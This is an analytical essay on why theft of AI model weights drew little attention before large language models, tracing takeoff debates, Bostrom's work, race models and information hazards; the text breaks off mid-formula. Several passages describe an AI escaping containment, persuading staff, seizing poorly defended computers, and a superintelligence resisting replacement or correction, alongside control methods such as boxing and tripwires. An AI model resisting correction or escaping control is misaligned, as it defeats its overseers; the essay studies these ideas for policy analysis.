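# Why protecting model weights stayed a minor theme before large language models

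## What model weights are and why anyone would steal them

Model weights are the numbers that an artificial intelligence (AI) system acquires during training. They are stored in ordinary computer files, and anyone who copies the files can run the system with a modest amount of extra code, without having paid to train it. The companies that build the most capable systems now guard these files closely, and theft of weights has been a central concern in AI policy since about 2023. Before about 2020, people who wrote about the dangers of advanced AI hardly discussed it.

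### How training produces the file

Modern AI systems depend on data, algorithms and computing power, which Ben Buchanan called the "AI triad" in *The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security Strategy*, a 2020 paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The algorithm is usually a neural network, which consists of layers of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a numerical strength, which engineers call a weight (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report*, second edition, 2026).

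To train a language model, engineers roughly do the following: they give the network a stretch of text and have it predict the next word. A training program compares the prediction with the actual next word, then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made that word more probable. It repeats this across an enormous quantity of text. Nobody could write the weights by hand. Engineers often call them "parameters", a term that also covers a smaller set of learned numbers called biases, though "weights" usually includes the biases too.

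GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI described in 2020, shows the scale of the work. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) report training it on 300 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words (four tokens make about three English words). They estimate that this took 3.14 × 10²³ operations. For each token, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition, and working out the corrections triples those two operations to six. Multiplying six operations by 174.6 billion weights and 300 billion tokens gives the total.

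Running the finished model takes only the first two of those six operations. By the same arithmetic, GPT-3 uses about 350 billion operations per token, so training it took as much computation as running it on 900 billion tokens. The main reason to steal weights is to run the model without paying to train it.

The size of the file is the number of weights multiplied by the number of bytes used to store each one. GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in 2019, has 1.5 billion weights, which take up 6 gigabytes at four bytes each. GPT-3 has 175 billion, which take up 350 gigabytes at two bytes each, the half-precision format used in its training. Over a connection of 100 megabits per second, GPT-2 would take eight minutes to copy and GPT-3 a little under eight hours. RAND (2024), an American non-profit research organisation, put the weights of the later GPT-4 in the terabytes. Its researchers counted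 this as some help to the defender, because a very large copy is easier to notice and stop.

### What each asset is worth to a rival

OpenAI's 2019 announcement of GPT-2, *Better language models and their implications*, lists the dataset, the training code and the weights as separate things the company was withholding. A thief could also steal any one of them without the others.

The data may be the least exclusive of them. OpenAI built the GPT-2 dataset by collecting web pages linked on the discussion site Reddit, keeping only links that had earned at least three points from other users. A rival can assemble something similar from that description. A stolen dataset would save the rival a great deal of labour on cleaning and filtering, but much of the raw material is public or for sale.

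Thieves may also want a lab's code and its algorithmic secrets, meaning unpublished training methods and know-how that a rival could use repeatedly. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that between 2012 and 2023 better algorithms halved the computation needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. Some of the most valuable ideas are simple enough for a researcher to remember or let slip at a party, which makes them harder to protect than a file on a guarded server. But a training recipe is useful only to someone who has the chips, data and engineers to carry it out, or who can sell it to someone who does.

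Computing power is the one ingredient of a model that nobody can copy. Bengio and colleagues write that the main phase of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. A thief can steal time on another firm's machines, but stealing that much is hard to hide.

The weights are the product of the data, the methods and the computing power together, and a thief who has them doesn't need to obtain any of the three on the scale that training requires. According to RAND, the thief still needs only two things: enough computing power to run the model, and its architecture, the plan of the network's layers and connections, which might be inferred from the structure of the weights. RAND estimated the cost of running the model at under half a cent per thousand tokens, so that a million dollars would buy at least 200 billion tokens. It compared this with reported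 training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting models while they run, says that for many providers the trained model is the entire product, and that a competitor with a copy could serve it at negligible marginal cost.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues distinguish stealing a weight file, which gives immediate use of one model, from stealing a method, which gives the capacity to build later ones. Which is worth more depends on the thief. A well-funded laboratory that is a year behind might prefer the method, while a criminal group with a few dozen chips could not use the method at all.

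Besides making money, a thief may want to use a model without the company's controls. A company that sells access to a model can filter requests, watch for abuse and cut off customers. Someone who has the weights can avoid these controls and also retrain the model to remove its refusals. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) lists this risk, along with commercial loss and the loss of a national lead, as a reason to protect weights.

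### When theft deserves worry

Theft of a weight file is a serious concern only when five conditions hold, at least roughly.

1. *The file holds most of the value.* This fails if the worth of a product lies in its customers, in a constant supply of fresh data, or in the ideas behind it. A chat service, for example, consists of one or more models together with filters, web access and other software, and the weights are only part of that.
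2. *Replication is slow or expensive.* Replication means training an equivalent model afresh from published or guessed methods. According to *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for regulating AI, the most that anyone had spent on training a single model by 2017 was about $600,000; by 2024 the figure was over $100 million. Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, can undercut this condition, since it transfers some of the ability without the file.
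3. *The thief can run the model.* A file of 6 gigabytes runs on a single good computer. One of 350 gigabytes needs many chips working together and people who know how to arrange them.
4. *There is a lead worth taking.* If the thief already has something nearly as good, the theft buys little. Estimates differ on how much there is to take. *AI Security Priorities* warns that theft could erase potentially years of advantage, whereas Bengio and colleagues put the best closed models less than one year ahead of the best open-weight models, meaning those whose weights anyone may download. The second figure rests on benchmark scores, which may miss part of the gap, but it does make a saving of several years hard to credit for a thief who has the chips to run what is already free.
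5. *The weights are not already public.* RAND excluded openly released models from its study because nothing is gained by securing one copy of a file that anyone can have. OpenAI put the full GPT-2 in that position in November 2019, when it published the weights.

These conditions are matters of degree, and how much each one matters depends on the thief. A government that wants to know exactly what a rival's military can do may find a model worth stealing even if it already has an equally good one. For most thieves, however, if any one condition fails, there is little reason to steal the model.

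### The saving from theft

The conditions about replication, running costs and a lead can be folded into one quantity, the saving from theft. It is the cost of the cheapest lawful route to an equally good model in working order, less the cost of stealing the weights and running them:

saving = L − (T + R)

Here L is the cost of the lawful route, including the cost of running the model at the end; T is the cost of the theft, including the risk of getting caught; and R is the cost of running the stolen copy. The sum should be done in both money and months, because the two answers can differ. A rich laboratory may care far more about the time than the money.

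In an invented case, a firm has a model that a competitor could replicate for $60 million in 14 months. Setting up the machines to run it costs $5 million and takes a month, so L is $65 million and 15 months. Stealing the file would cost $8 million, mostly to recruit an insider, and take four months. Including the same setup, the thief spends $13 million and five months. That saves $52 million and ten months, so the firm should expect somebody to try.

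If another company then publishes the weights of an equally good model, the lawful route only requires downloading and running that model, which costs $5 million and takes one month. The thief would still spend $13 million and five months, so theft would now cost $8 million more and take four months longer than the lawful route, even though the firm's own file and its security have not changed.

Whether an alternative is "equally good" under this definition depends on what the person wants to do with the model. Paying the owner for access is often the cheapest lawful route by far, but it doesn't help someone who wants to do what the owner forbids. For that person, L is the cost of training a model or of downloading an open one and stripping its safeguards, which may be very high. The calculation also leaves out the harm to everyone else. A theft that saved the thief only a little could still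 put a dangerous system in the hands of people who would misuse it, so a small saving is a reason to expect fewer attempts, but it doesn't mean a successful one would be harmless.

### A minor theme, and how to explain one

Weight theft was a minor theme before large language models. Many older books contain a sentence about stolen AI systems, but nobody published an analysis of who might steal weights and how, no standard defined adequate protection, and few people worked on the problem.

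For the RAND study, by contrast, researchers interviewed 32 experts, sorted attackers into five classes by resources and skill, and listed ways to get at the weights. They had experts judge how feasible each method was for each class of attacker, then described five levels of security to match. In the same year, *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) used three scenarios to test the United States government's readiness for an AI emergency. One was the theft of weights by a foreign actor, and the others were loss of control and biological weapons.

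Five explanations for the earlier neglect are worth testing:

- *A single project.* Writers expected one project, perhaps run by a government, to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do most intellectual work that people do, and so they either pictured no rival thief or left the guarding to the state.
- *Ideas over files.* They thought that the secret worth keeping was the insight into how to build such a system, which would be worth far more than any trained file.
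- *Small, cheap models.* The models that existed at the time cost little to train, and researchers commonly gave them away.
- *Sudden takeoff.* They expected the passage from roughly human-level AI to far greater ability to take days or months, too short a time for a thief to make use of a copy.
- *Easy replication.* They assumed that competent researchers could soon rebuild any important model, as the people behind *OpenGPT-2*, a 2019 remake of GPT-2, argued when they cited the "relative ease of replicating" the original.

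Most of these amount to a belief that one of the five conditions failed. If ideas matter most, the file does not hold the value. If takeoff is sudden, the leader is too far ahead to catch before the thief has the copy running. If models are small or replication is easy, the condition that replication is slow or expensive fails. These two explanations still differ, since a model can cost $50 million and be easy to remake for any of several laboratories with that much to spend. The single-project explanation fits least neatly. In one version there is no thief, and in the other the danger remains but writers thought dealing with it was someone else's job.

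Explaining why people did not write about something is hard, because they rarely record their reasons. Anyone asked in 2024 why they ignored weight theft in 2014 can give a sensible reason they never considered at the time. A more mundane alternative to all five explanations is that the field was small and overlooked many things.

Three tests help in judging whether an assumption explains the lack of concern about theft. The first is whether people held the assumption, as shown by what they wrote at the time or what they did, such as giving their models away. The second is whether people who dropped the assumption worried more. If belief in sudden takeoff explains the silence, then writers who expected takeoff to last years should have written more about theft. The third is timing. If people were unconcerned because models were cheap, concern should have grown as models became expensive,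 perhaps with some delay. Models grew quickly in size. Brown and colleagues trace the largest language models of their type from 100 million parameters to 17 billion in the years before GPT-3, which was ten times larger again.

The second test is the most informative of the three and the hardest to apply. Someone who gave up one assumption may have kept another that alone made theft look unimportant. For example, a writer could expect a slow takeoff with many rival projects and still think the ideas were what needed guarding, so that writer's silence about theft would be weak evidence against the takeoff explanation. A clean test needs people who had dropped all the assumptions but one, and the early field was too small to include many of them.

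## 2000–2014: sudden takeoff, one winning project and the state as guard

One rough test of the takeoff explanation is to compare Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Both expected machine intelligence to transform the world, but they disagreed about how suddenly it would do so and argued about it on a blog in late 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. "Foom" was their word for a sudden leap in one system's ability.

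### One leap or many small steps

Yudkowsky expected a sudden leap that would begin when a small team wrote an AI system that was good at designing AI systems. The system would improve its own design, the improved version would be better at finding the next improvement, and the cycle would speed up. He expected this process, called recursive self-improvement, to take weeks or hours, and he didn't think it would need much computing power. At the end, one system would be far more capable than any other, and every other project would be too late.

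Hanson explained his doubts by imagining a company called UberTool, which makes tools for improving tools and keeps its best improvements to itself until it can suddenly dominate most industries. He asked how much evidence a venture capitalist would want before believing in it. The closest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, an engineer whose team invented the computer mouse. Engelbart understood by 1962 that people could use computers to build better computer tools, and in 1968 he showed a thousand professionals a working system with a mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. He lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed. Hanson doubted that a few more insights would have saved him, because effective tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

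Hanson therefore expected many projects that would depend on one another, trading and copying parts over years. In one post he listed the factors that decide how far the best competitor gets ahead of its rivals. The lead is larger when competitors' resources differ greatly or when a design depends on a few crucial choices. It is smaller when firms need each other's inputs, and it shrinks as "info leaks" let competitors learn more about each other's efforts and copy the best one. He thought information leaked much more easily by the time of farming and industry, and that this was the main reason those innovations had produced less lopsided winners than some earlier ones.

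Hanson concluded that anyone who feared that one competitor would dominate all the others should want more of whatever narrows the gap between them, including leaks. He probably had in mind employees who change jobs and rivals who take a product apart. But a stolen file also narrows the gap, so for someone with his view, theft was closer to a safeguard than a danger.

After Hanson reworded a sentence that Yudkowsky objected to, Yudkowsky accepted every factor on the list and added more. One was that several parties can use a good design at once, unless patents prevent it, but cannot share computing power. He wrote that an AI that took over all the poorly defended computers on the internet might then defend them against other AIs. So computer security did come up in the debate, but with the AI as the attacker.

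### How long a thief has

A thief has much less time in a sudden takeoff than in a slow one. Suppose a thief needs one month to get useful work out of a stolen copy. A copy made in the middle of a one-week takeoff would be useless, because the original would finish more than three weeks before the copy was ready. If the takeoff lasts two years, a copy made at any point in the first 23 months will be running before the end. On this reckoning, anyone who expected Yudkowsky's takeoff could reasonably ignore thieves, since the takeoff would be over before they could use what they stole.

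But expecting a sudden takeoff only shortens the time in which theft is useful. It doesn't lower the value of the system. A thief could copy the system five weeks before the takeoff and have it running when the original started to improve itself. If the original is about to become the most powerful thing in the world, that copy is worth more than anything ever stolen.

How useful a stolen early copy is depends on what starts the takeoff. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who then directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, described several possibilities. In one, a single key insight long eludes the programmers, and the system jumps from below human level to far above it once they find it. A thief who copied the system a week before the discovery would have only an unremarkable system. In another, the system already reasons roughly as well as a person and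 lacks only knowledge. Bostrom imagined an AI that reads with the understanding of a ten-year-old, but at machine speed, and masters the Library of Congress within weeks. A thief's copy could read the same books. A lack of computing power wouldn't stop the thief either, at least for a system that started small, since Bostrom estimated that a program running on one personal computer could be scaled up by a factor of thousands for a million dollars.

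A thief would also have to know which project to steal from. Bostrom thought that the path to AI might have no obvious milestones, so success could come without warning, and that in a fast takeoff people might not notice anything unusual until it was too late. This is a better argument for ignoring thieves than the shortness of the takeoff, because people don't usually steal things they think are worthless. It is weaker against an intelligence agency that routinely copies the work of every serious project. Bostrom also allowed that outsiders might intervene before the takeoff if they believed a particular project was close to success.

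Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the nearly finished system sits on its owner's machines for six months before the takeoff, that spies have a 2 per cent chance of copying it in any given month, and that they need a month to use the copy. With a one-week takeoff, the spies have roughly five months to steal it in time to use it, and their chance of success is about 10 per cent. With a two-year takeoff they have 29 months, and the chance is about 44 per cent. Sudden takeoff therefore makes a useful theft less than a quarter as likely, but a successful thief would gain much more. Anyone who took Yudkowsky's picture seriously should have worried about even a 10 per cent chance of a thief gaining control of the world.

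In Hanson's picture, a thief would have years to act but little worth stealing. If dozens of firms sell each other components, stealing one saves the thief only the price of buying it, and no single file contains much of the total value. Hanson's lack of concern about theft is therefore little evidence for or against the takeoff explanation, because he rejected both sudden takeoff and the idea of a dominant project whose system would be worth stealing.

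### From a fast takeoff to a single winner

Six years after the debate, Bostrom turned the question of speed into something closer to a calculation. He wrote the speed at which a system improves as a fraction:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the skilled design effort spent on improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. The effort comes from the project's staff, the rest of the world and, increasingly, the system itself. Bostrom used the term "crossover" for the point at which the system contributes more than everyone else combined.

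To illustrate, he supposed that outside effort stays constant at some level *c* and that the system's ability, *I*, doubles every 18 months at first. Ability growing at that pace under constant effort implies that recalcitrance falls in inverse proportion to ability. Once the system adds its own effort, the equation becomes

d*I*/d*t* = (*c* + *I*) × *I*

The next doubling after the crossover takes 7.5 months instead of 18. Ability grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months, and at 18 months the formula gives infinity, though physical limits would interfere before then.

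Bostrom did not include theft in this model, but it is easy to add. If a thief copies the system at the crossover and needs a month to get it running, the original will improve by about 8 per cent during that month. With a theft two months before the end, it will double. If the thief then puts as much outside effort into the copy as the owner puts into the original, the copy will follow the same curve, one month behind. Theft could thus reduce a lead of several years to one month. The owner would still win if one month were long enough to disable every rival, which is possible because nearly all of the growth comes at the end.

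In the book's fifth chapter, Bostrom asked whether the leading project would gain a decisive strategic advantage, which he defined as a lead in technology and other areas large enough to let one project dominate the world completely. He compared the duration of the takeoff with the usual time gap between a leading project and its nearest follower. If the takeoff is shorter than the gap, the leader completes its takeoff before any other project begins one.

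To estimate the gap between leader and follower, he looked at six military and space technologies of the twentieth century. The follower arrived about 49 months after the leader for the fission bomb, 36 for the fusion bomb, 4 for launching a satellite, 1 for launching a person, 4 for the intercontinental missile, and 60 for the missile that carries several independently aimed warheads. These gaps are longer than a fast takeoff, which in this chapter means hours, days or weeks, and shorter than a slow one, which takes many years or decades. He thought a moderate takeoff, lasting months or years, could go either way. The comparison below sets the thief's one-month delay beside the six gaps.

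| Length of takeoff | Months after it starts in which theft still pays | Gaps longer than the takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 0 | 6 of 6 |
| 2 months | 1 | 5 of 6 |
| 1 year | 11 | 3 of 6 |
| 2 years | 23 | 3 of 6 |
| 10 years | 119 | 0 of 6 |

The middle rows fit the takeoff explanation poorly. With a takeoff of one or two years, half of the historical gaps are still long enough for a single project to win outright, and a thief has nearly the whole period in which to act. Someone could therefore expect a single winner and still have good reason to worry about theft. Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff was more likely than a slow one, so he was not relying on a takeoff of a week.

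One of Bostrom's examples shows what theft could do in a takeoff of intermediate speed. Two projects, one with a six-month lead, each need a year to go from human level to strong superintelligence (ability far beyond that of all humanity combined). Each takes nine months to reach the crossover and three more to finish. The leader finishes in month 12, three months before the follower reaches its crossover, and can use that time to shut the follower down. If the follower steals the leader's system at the crossover in month 9 and spends a month setting it up, it finishes in month 13. The lead is then one month instead of six, and the outcome Bostrom described is no longer safe to assume.

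Bostrom wrote that imitation acts as a headwind against the leader, and that in many of his technology races the follower had benefited from espionage. The gaps of 1 to 60 months therefore already include the effects of spying, which is some evidence that theft had not closed the gap between projects in the past. That evidence doesn't transfer very well to AI, because Soviet physicists who had stolen a description of a bomb still had to produce plutonium and build the bomb, whereas someone who copies a finished AI system already has the system. Bostrom suggested that large software projects might be a closer comparison than bombs, but found it hard to give clear examples of their typical lags.

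One of his older examples is also a theft. China kept the secret of making silk for more than two thousand years, and punished with death anyone who revealed it or took silkworms out of the country. Around AD 300, a Japanese expedition captured some silkworm eggs and four girls, who were forced to explain the craft. Those thieves needed the girls' knowledge as well as the eggs, but someone who stole an AI system that can run on ordinary computers would have less need for its makers' knowledge.

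Bostrom also expected the AI system to make its project harder to steal from. Human organisations struggle to keep trade secrets because employees have interests of their own. The parts of an AI need not have separate interests, and it would have no disgruntled employees for a competitor to poach or bribe. This applies only after the AI has taken over most of the work, because until then human staff have access to the system.

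In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) recalled hearing people describe an original "Bostrom/Yudkowsky paradigm", in which a single AI built by a single project takes off by itself and gains a decisive advantage, and then call the idea very unrealistic. Their summary fits Yudkowsky better than Bostrom, who gave a 26-page chapter to a world in which no one wins. Kokotajlo wanted to show that a gradual takeoff could also end with one project on top, but he later added a note that his argument had contained "a big mistake". His report is still useful evidence that, five years after Bostrom's book, the people he heard remembered the early literature as being about one project.

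### Governments as owners, thieves and guards

The single project in Yudkowsky's picture is a small private team. Bostrom took that possibility seriously and did not rule out a lone hacker, because the last critical idea might come from one person who put together decades of published work. But he thought such a project wouldn't stay private for long if a government noticed it. Given the stakes, a state would probably try to nationalise any project on its territory that seemed close to takeoff. If intelligence agencies were already watching for such projects, promising private ones would probably be under surveillance, and the host state could take them over or shut them down.

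Bostrom mentioned theft directly in this passage. He wrote that a powerful state might try to acquire a project in another country through espionage, theft, kidnapping, bribery, threats or military conquest, and might destroy the project if it couldn't acquire it. The list is accurate but takes up one sentence. He went on to ask whether governments would see an intelligence explosion coming, how they might track researchers and how a secret project could hide behind an ordinary software company. Throughout, he treated spying as a way to find the project and didn't discuss how the project might keep spies out.

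The explanation that writers left security to the state fits this silence fairly well. If the army runs the project, the army will guard it, and a philosopher has little to add about security. Bostrom never wrote this, though. It is an inference from his expectation of nationalisation, and its obvious weakness is that a government project, even if it is better guarded than a start-up, also attracts more capable thieves. The standard example is the wartime atomic project, which Soviet spies infiltrated despite its military security. Bostrom knew that history well enough to use the bomb as the first of his six races.

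The same problem appears in his discussion of an international project. He listed the International Space Station, the Human Genome Project and the Large Hadron Collider as precedents, but noted that countries had shared those mainly to split the cost. A country might refuse to join a shared AI project for fear that other members would siphon off its insights and use them in a covert project at home. He wrote that any such project would have to overcome major security challenges and would need a good deal of trust to get started. Even wartime allies had hidden things from each other. The United States concealed the bomb project from the Soviet Union, and Britain concealed its success in breaking the Enigma code. He saw the danger of insiders passing on secrets, but treated it as a reason why countries might not cooperate rather than as a practical problem to solve.

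Bostrom's advice to activists explains the neglect better than his expectation of nationalisation does. He argued that a small group would find it harder to affect the outcome if states were actively involved. Private individuals could therefore do the most good in scenarios where the big players remain relatively oblivious, or where early efforts change how those players get involved. He advised activists to consider focusing most of their planning on these scenarios, even if they thought the big players were more likely to end up in charge.

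An activist who followed Bostrom's advice exactly would not work on preventing theft. The most capable thieves are intelligence services, which would not be trying to steal anything in a scenario where states pay no attention, and the activist would not be working on scenarios where they are trying. That leaves rival companies and criminals, who may not realise what they would be stealing either. Of the reasons written down at the time, this one best explains how a small community might have spent its effort, and it doesn't require anyone to have thought that theft was unlikely or harmless. But it dates from the end of the period, so it can't have guided the people who ignored theft in 2008, unless they had reached the same conclusion without writing it down.

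Bostrom also remarked that intelligence agencies did not appear to be looking very hard for promising AI projects, presumably because hardly anyone thought superintelligence was imminent. The same belief may have kept his own circle from thinking about theft. In 2014 nobody owned an AI system that a foreign government would have taken risks to copy.

### A race in which nobody steals

The year before *Superintelligence* came out, Bostrom, Stuart Armstrong and Carl Shulman wrote a mathematical model of competing AI projects, where theft might be expected to appear. Shulman had written a guest post in the 2008 debate. Bostrom thanks both co-authors, Hanson and Yudkowsky in the book's acknowledgements, so these texts are more like one long conversation than independent evidence of what people believed.

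*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, *μ*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so a team can make up for lower capability by taking fewer precautions. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Enmity, *e*, measures how much each team minds losing, from 0 (it doesn't care who wins) to 1 (it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster).

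The three authors then look for an equilibrium, a set of choices that no team would want to change on its own. If no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself, every team chooses *s* = *μ*/(*en*), as long as that is less than 1. If *μ* and *e* are both 1, the risk of disaster is 50 per cent for two teams and 80 per cent for five.

Each team draws its capability once and keeps it. No team can take another team's capability, and the race ends when the first AI exists, so nobody can copy the finished system. In a footnote, Armstrong and colleagues list ways to refine the model, none of which involves theft: fuzzier information about capability, different levels of enmity between different teams, uncertainty about safety levels and outcomes, and a race that unfolds over time.

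Adding theft to the model takes one line. In the version where every team knows every other team's capability, the leader takes precautions up to *s* = Δ/*e*, where Δ is its lead over the runner-up. Beyond that point, the runner-up would be tempted to cut its own precautions and overtake. If *e* = 1 and the lead is 0.6, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6 and the risk of disaster is 40 per cent. If a spy brings the runner-up half of the difference, the lead falls to 0.3 and the risk rises to 70 per cent. If the spy brings all of it, the leader takes no precautions and disaster is certain. Theft therefore makes everyone less safe in this model, including the thief. The extreme result depends on the simple assumptions, and a real leader would respond in other ways, such as by hiring guards.

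That contradicts Hanson's advice. He wanted the competitors bunched together so that none would dominate, but in the race model bunching drives the leader to take risks. Whether someone sees leaks as dangerous therefore depends on which they fear more, domination by one project or an accident caused by haste. Both arguments had been made by 2013, but neither led anyone to study how leaks happen.

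Armstrong and colleagues did discuss secrecy, but about teams' capabilities. They found that teams take more risks when they know how capable they and their rivals are, and suggested that keeping this knowledge secret would help in some circumstances. They also recommended that groups build trust by sharing technologies and discoveries, and that they merge into joint projects, and noted that secrecy could hinder trust.

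### The AI as the intruder

When these writers thought about a system leaving its makers' computers, they usually imagined that it would leave by itself. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom gave four chapters, about 75 of the book's 260 pages, to how people might control a superintelligent system, what kind of system to build and what goals to give it. He gave about two pages to governments and the monitoring of projects. The control methods he described include boxing, which restricts the system's contact with the outside world, and tripwires, which are tests that shut the system down if it shows signs of danger. Armstrong, Bostrom and Anders Sandberg had already written in 2012 about boxing a question-answering AI.

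Discussion of theft at the time shows the same focus. *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014) opened an online reading group's discussion of Bostrom's chapter on decisive strategic advantage. When commenters there talked about theft, they meant an AI or its project stealing from everyone else. One argued that a project able to steal faster than the world economy grows could come to dominate it without doing any productive work. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied that such a project would have to be better at theft than the rest of the world. He thought it significantly more likely that an economically dominant firm would have its productive assets confiscated by force. This is the closest the exchange comes to anyone taking an AI from its owner, and Christiano had in mind an open seizure by an army or a police force.

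Yudkowsky and Bostrom treated the AI itself as the adversary because they were concerned with what it would want. In the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky complained that Hanson had used "unfriendly" to mean that one competitor dominates the rest. Yudkowsky used the word to describe what an AI system ultimately values and how it finally behaves. By his definition, a system more powerful than everything else could be perfectly friendly if it didn't kill people or order them about. What a system wants doesn't depend on who owns the computer it runs on. Bostrom wrote in his preface that an unfriendly superintelligence would prevent people from replacing it or changing its preferences. A thief would therefore have no more control over it than its makers.

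To anyone who believed this, theft seemed a minor concern, because stealing a superintelligence would not make it obey the thief. A dangerous one would destroy the thief along with everyone else, and a benevolent one would stay benevolent.

The argument is sound, but it applies only to a system that has already grown too strong for anyone to change. Before then, a thief could alter the goals of a stolen copy or remove any precautions its makers had added. Theft would also put the system in the hands of someone who had shown little respect for rules, which matters a great deal if a careful team has a better chance of survival than a careless one. On Yudkowsky's own assumptions, then, a thief could do the most harm in the months before takeoff.

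Escape and theft have much in common, because both end with the system running on machines its makers don't control. A sealed room without a network connection would hinder a hacker as well as an AI. Searching technicians on their way out would catch anyone carrying a copy, whether bribed by a foreign government or persuaded by the AI. People who worked on boxing were therefore working on part of the theft problem without calling it that.

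However, precautions against theft need to start earlier than precautions against escape. A weak system can't plan its own escape, so someone who worries only about escape has no reason to isolate it until it is clever enough to be dangerous, but a thief can copy it long before then.

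## 2008–2018: ideas, not trained files, as the secret to keep

Between 2008 and 2018, people who worried about advanced AI tried to keep some things secret, mostly ideas. Many of them thought AGI required a few insights into how thinking works. On that view, anyone who had the insights could build the system on computers already for sale, so the dangerous secret was a design that a person could remember.

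Protecting a design takes different precautions from protecting a file. A ten-page research paper holds about 30 kilobytes of text, and the weights of GPT-2 take up 200,000 times as much space. A researcher can remember the paper, so the owners of an idea have to decide who hears it and whether to publish it, and those were the precautions people discussed.

### Architecture and content

In the 2008 debate, Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about where an AI system's ability would come from and how fast it would grow. Yudkowsky stressed architecture, meaning the basic design that determines how a mind learns, searches for solutions and uses what it knows. One of his main arguments was that evolution turned an ape's brain into a human one in a few million years through a fairly small set of changes, and humans then took over the planet. He inferred that the right few changes to an AI's design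 could matter far more than extra knowledge or computing power.

Hanson stressed content, the many facts and skills that a mind accumulates. He admired Cyc, a project whose staff had been entering common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand since the 1980s. Its founder, Douglas Lenat, had earlier written Eurisko, a program that searched for useful rules of thumb, including rules for finding better rules. Yudkowsky thought highly of Eurisko's architecture. Hanson pointed out that Lenat had concluded from Eurisko that architecture was overrated and that programs learned slowly because they knew so little.

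Neither view gave much reason to worry about stolen files. If the design matters most, a thief can get it by copying the finished program, but anyone can also get it from a good enough description. If content matters most, the valuable part is in files, but Hanson expected many organisations to build up content and trade it. Yudkowsky also doubted that AI systems with different designs could easily exchange what they had learned. If he was right, a rival would have little use for a database taken from someone else's system, though a thief could still take the whole system and run it unchanged.

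The large language models that came later fit neither position. Most of what such a model can do comes from content absorbed from an enormous quantity of text, and all of that content is stored in one file that usually belongs to one company. Hanson was right that content would matter, but he expected it to have many owners. Yudkowsky expected one system to pull ahead, but he thought its advantage would lie in its design. Neither man believed both that content was the valuable part and that one project would own most of it, a combination that would have given them good reason to worry about theft.

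In December 2015, days after OpenAI's founders announced their laboratory, Scott Alexander posted the essay *Should AI Be Open?* on his blog, Slate Star Codex. It illustrates the belief that the secret to protect was an AI's design. In its story, a careful Dr. Good and her team discover the basic principles of AI but put off building a superintelligence until they have done the safety work. They put their findings on the internet, and a Dr. Amoral downloads the plans, loads them onto his supercomputer and switches it on.

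The story has no training run. Dr. Amoral needs a powerful computer, but he doesn't need to collect data, hire engineers or run thousands of chips for months to get a working system. If the principles really are enough, publishing them is as bad as handing over the finished system, and a thief has no reason to steal anything else.

### Information hazards and kinds of openness

Bostrom's 2011 paper *Information Hazards* had already supplied terms for this worry. It defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. The paper distinguished data hazards from idea hazards. The genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen is a data hazard, because a laboratory can use it to make the pathogen. An idea hazard doesn't require such detail, so the idea that nuclear fission could power a bomb was dangerous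 before anyone had a blueprint.

A file of weights fits the description of a data hazard very well. It is long and exact, a summary of it would be useless, and someone with the right equipment can turn it directly into the dangerous thing. The concept AI safety researchers used therefore covered weight theft from the start, but the later debate over publication was about ideas and code.

That debate grew after OpenAI's founders announced the laboratory. In *Clopen AI*, Krakovna (2016) asked which aspects of AI research should be open and which closed, and noted that people disagreed about this both inside and outside the AI safety community. *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (Bostrom, 2017) was the most thorough treatment at the time, and Bostrom knew of no earlier academic work on the question. He used "openness" as shorthand for promptly releasing all relevant source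 code and platforms and publishing freely about algorithms and scientific insights. He judged several other kinds of openness separately.

| What a project is open about | Bostrom's judgement |
|---|---|
| Science, algorithms and source code | Good in the near term; risky close to advanced AI, because it tightens the race |
| Data | Much like code, though a data set often serves only one application and may contain private information |
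| Safety techniques | Good, unless it gives away too much else |
| Capabilities and expected progress | Mixed: it helps society prepare, but may make the race worse |
| Values, goals, plans and governance | Generally welcome |

He did not include trained weights among the kinds he considered, and he did not discuss outsiders stealing what a closed project kept secret. He did describe ideas leaking through staff and interns, who take them along when they move between companies. He also noted that secrecy makes recruitment harder, because researchers like to publish and build a reputation, and the most capable young researchers have the most to gain from doing so.

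Leaving out weights affects one of Bostrom's conclusions. He argued that if everybody had the same algorithms and code, projects would differ mainly in computing power and data. Computing power is fairly widely distributed, money can buy it, and governments can control it to some extent, whereas one company or a handful of people might make a crucial algorithmic breakthrough. He concluded that openness would shift influence over advanced AI towards those who already had wealth and power, at least if hardware was the bottleneck.

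If the weights were released or stolen, a group that could never afford the training run could still have the system. The hardware advantage would shrink, although a rich owner could still run many more copies.

In a note, Bostrom gave a small model of how ideas decide the race, which he called too simple to be realistic. Building an AI takes *k* key ideas, and each idea occurs to researchers at a rate of *r* per researcher-year. After *y* years, the chance that one person working alone has had a particular idea is

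*p* = 1 − e^(−*ry*)

For a group of *n* people who share everything, the chance is

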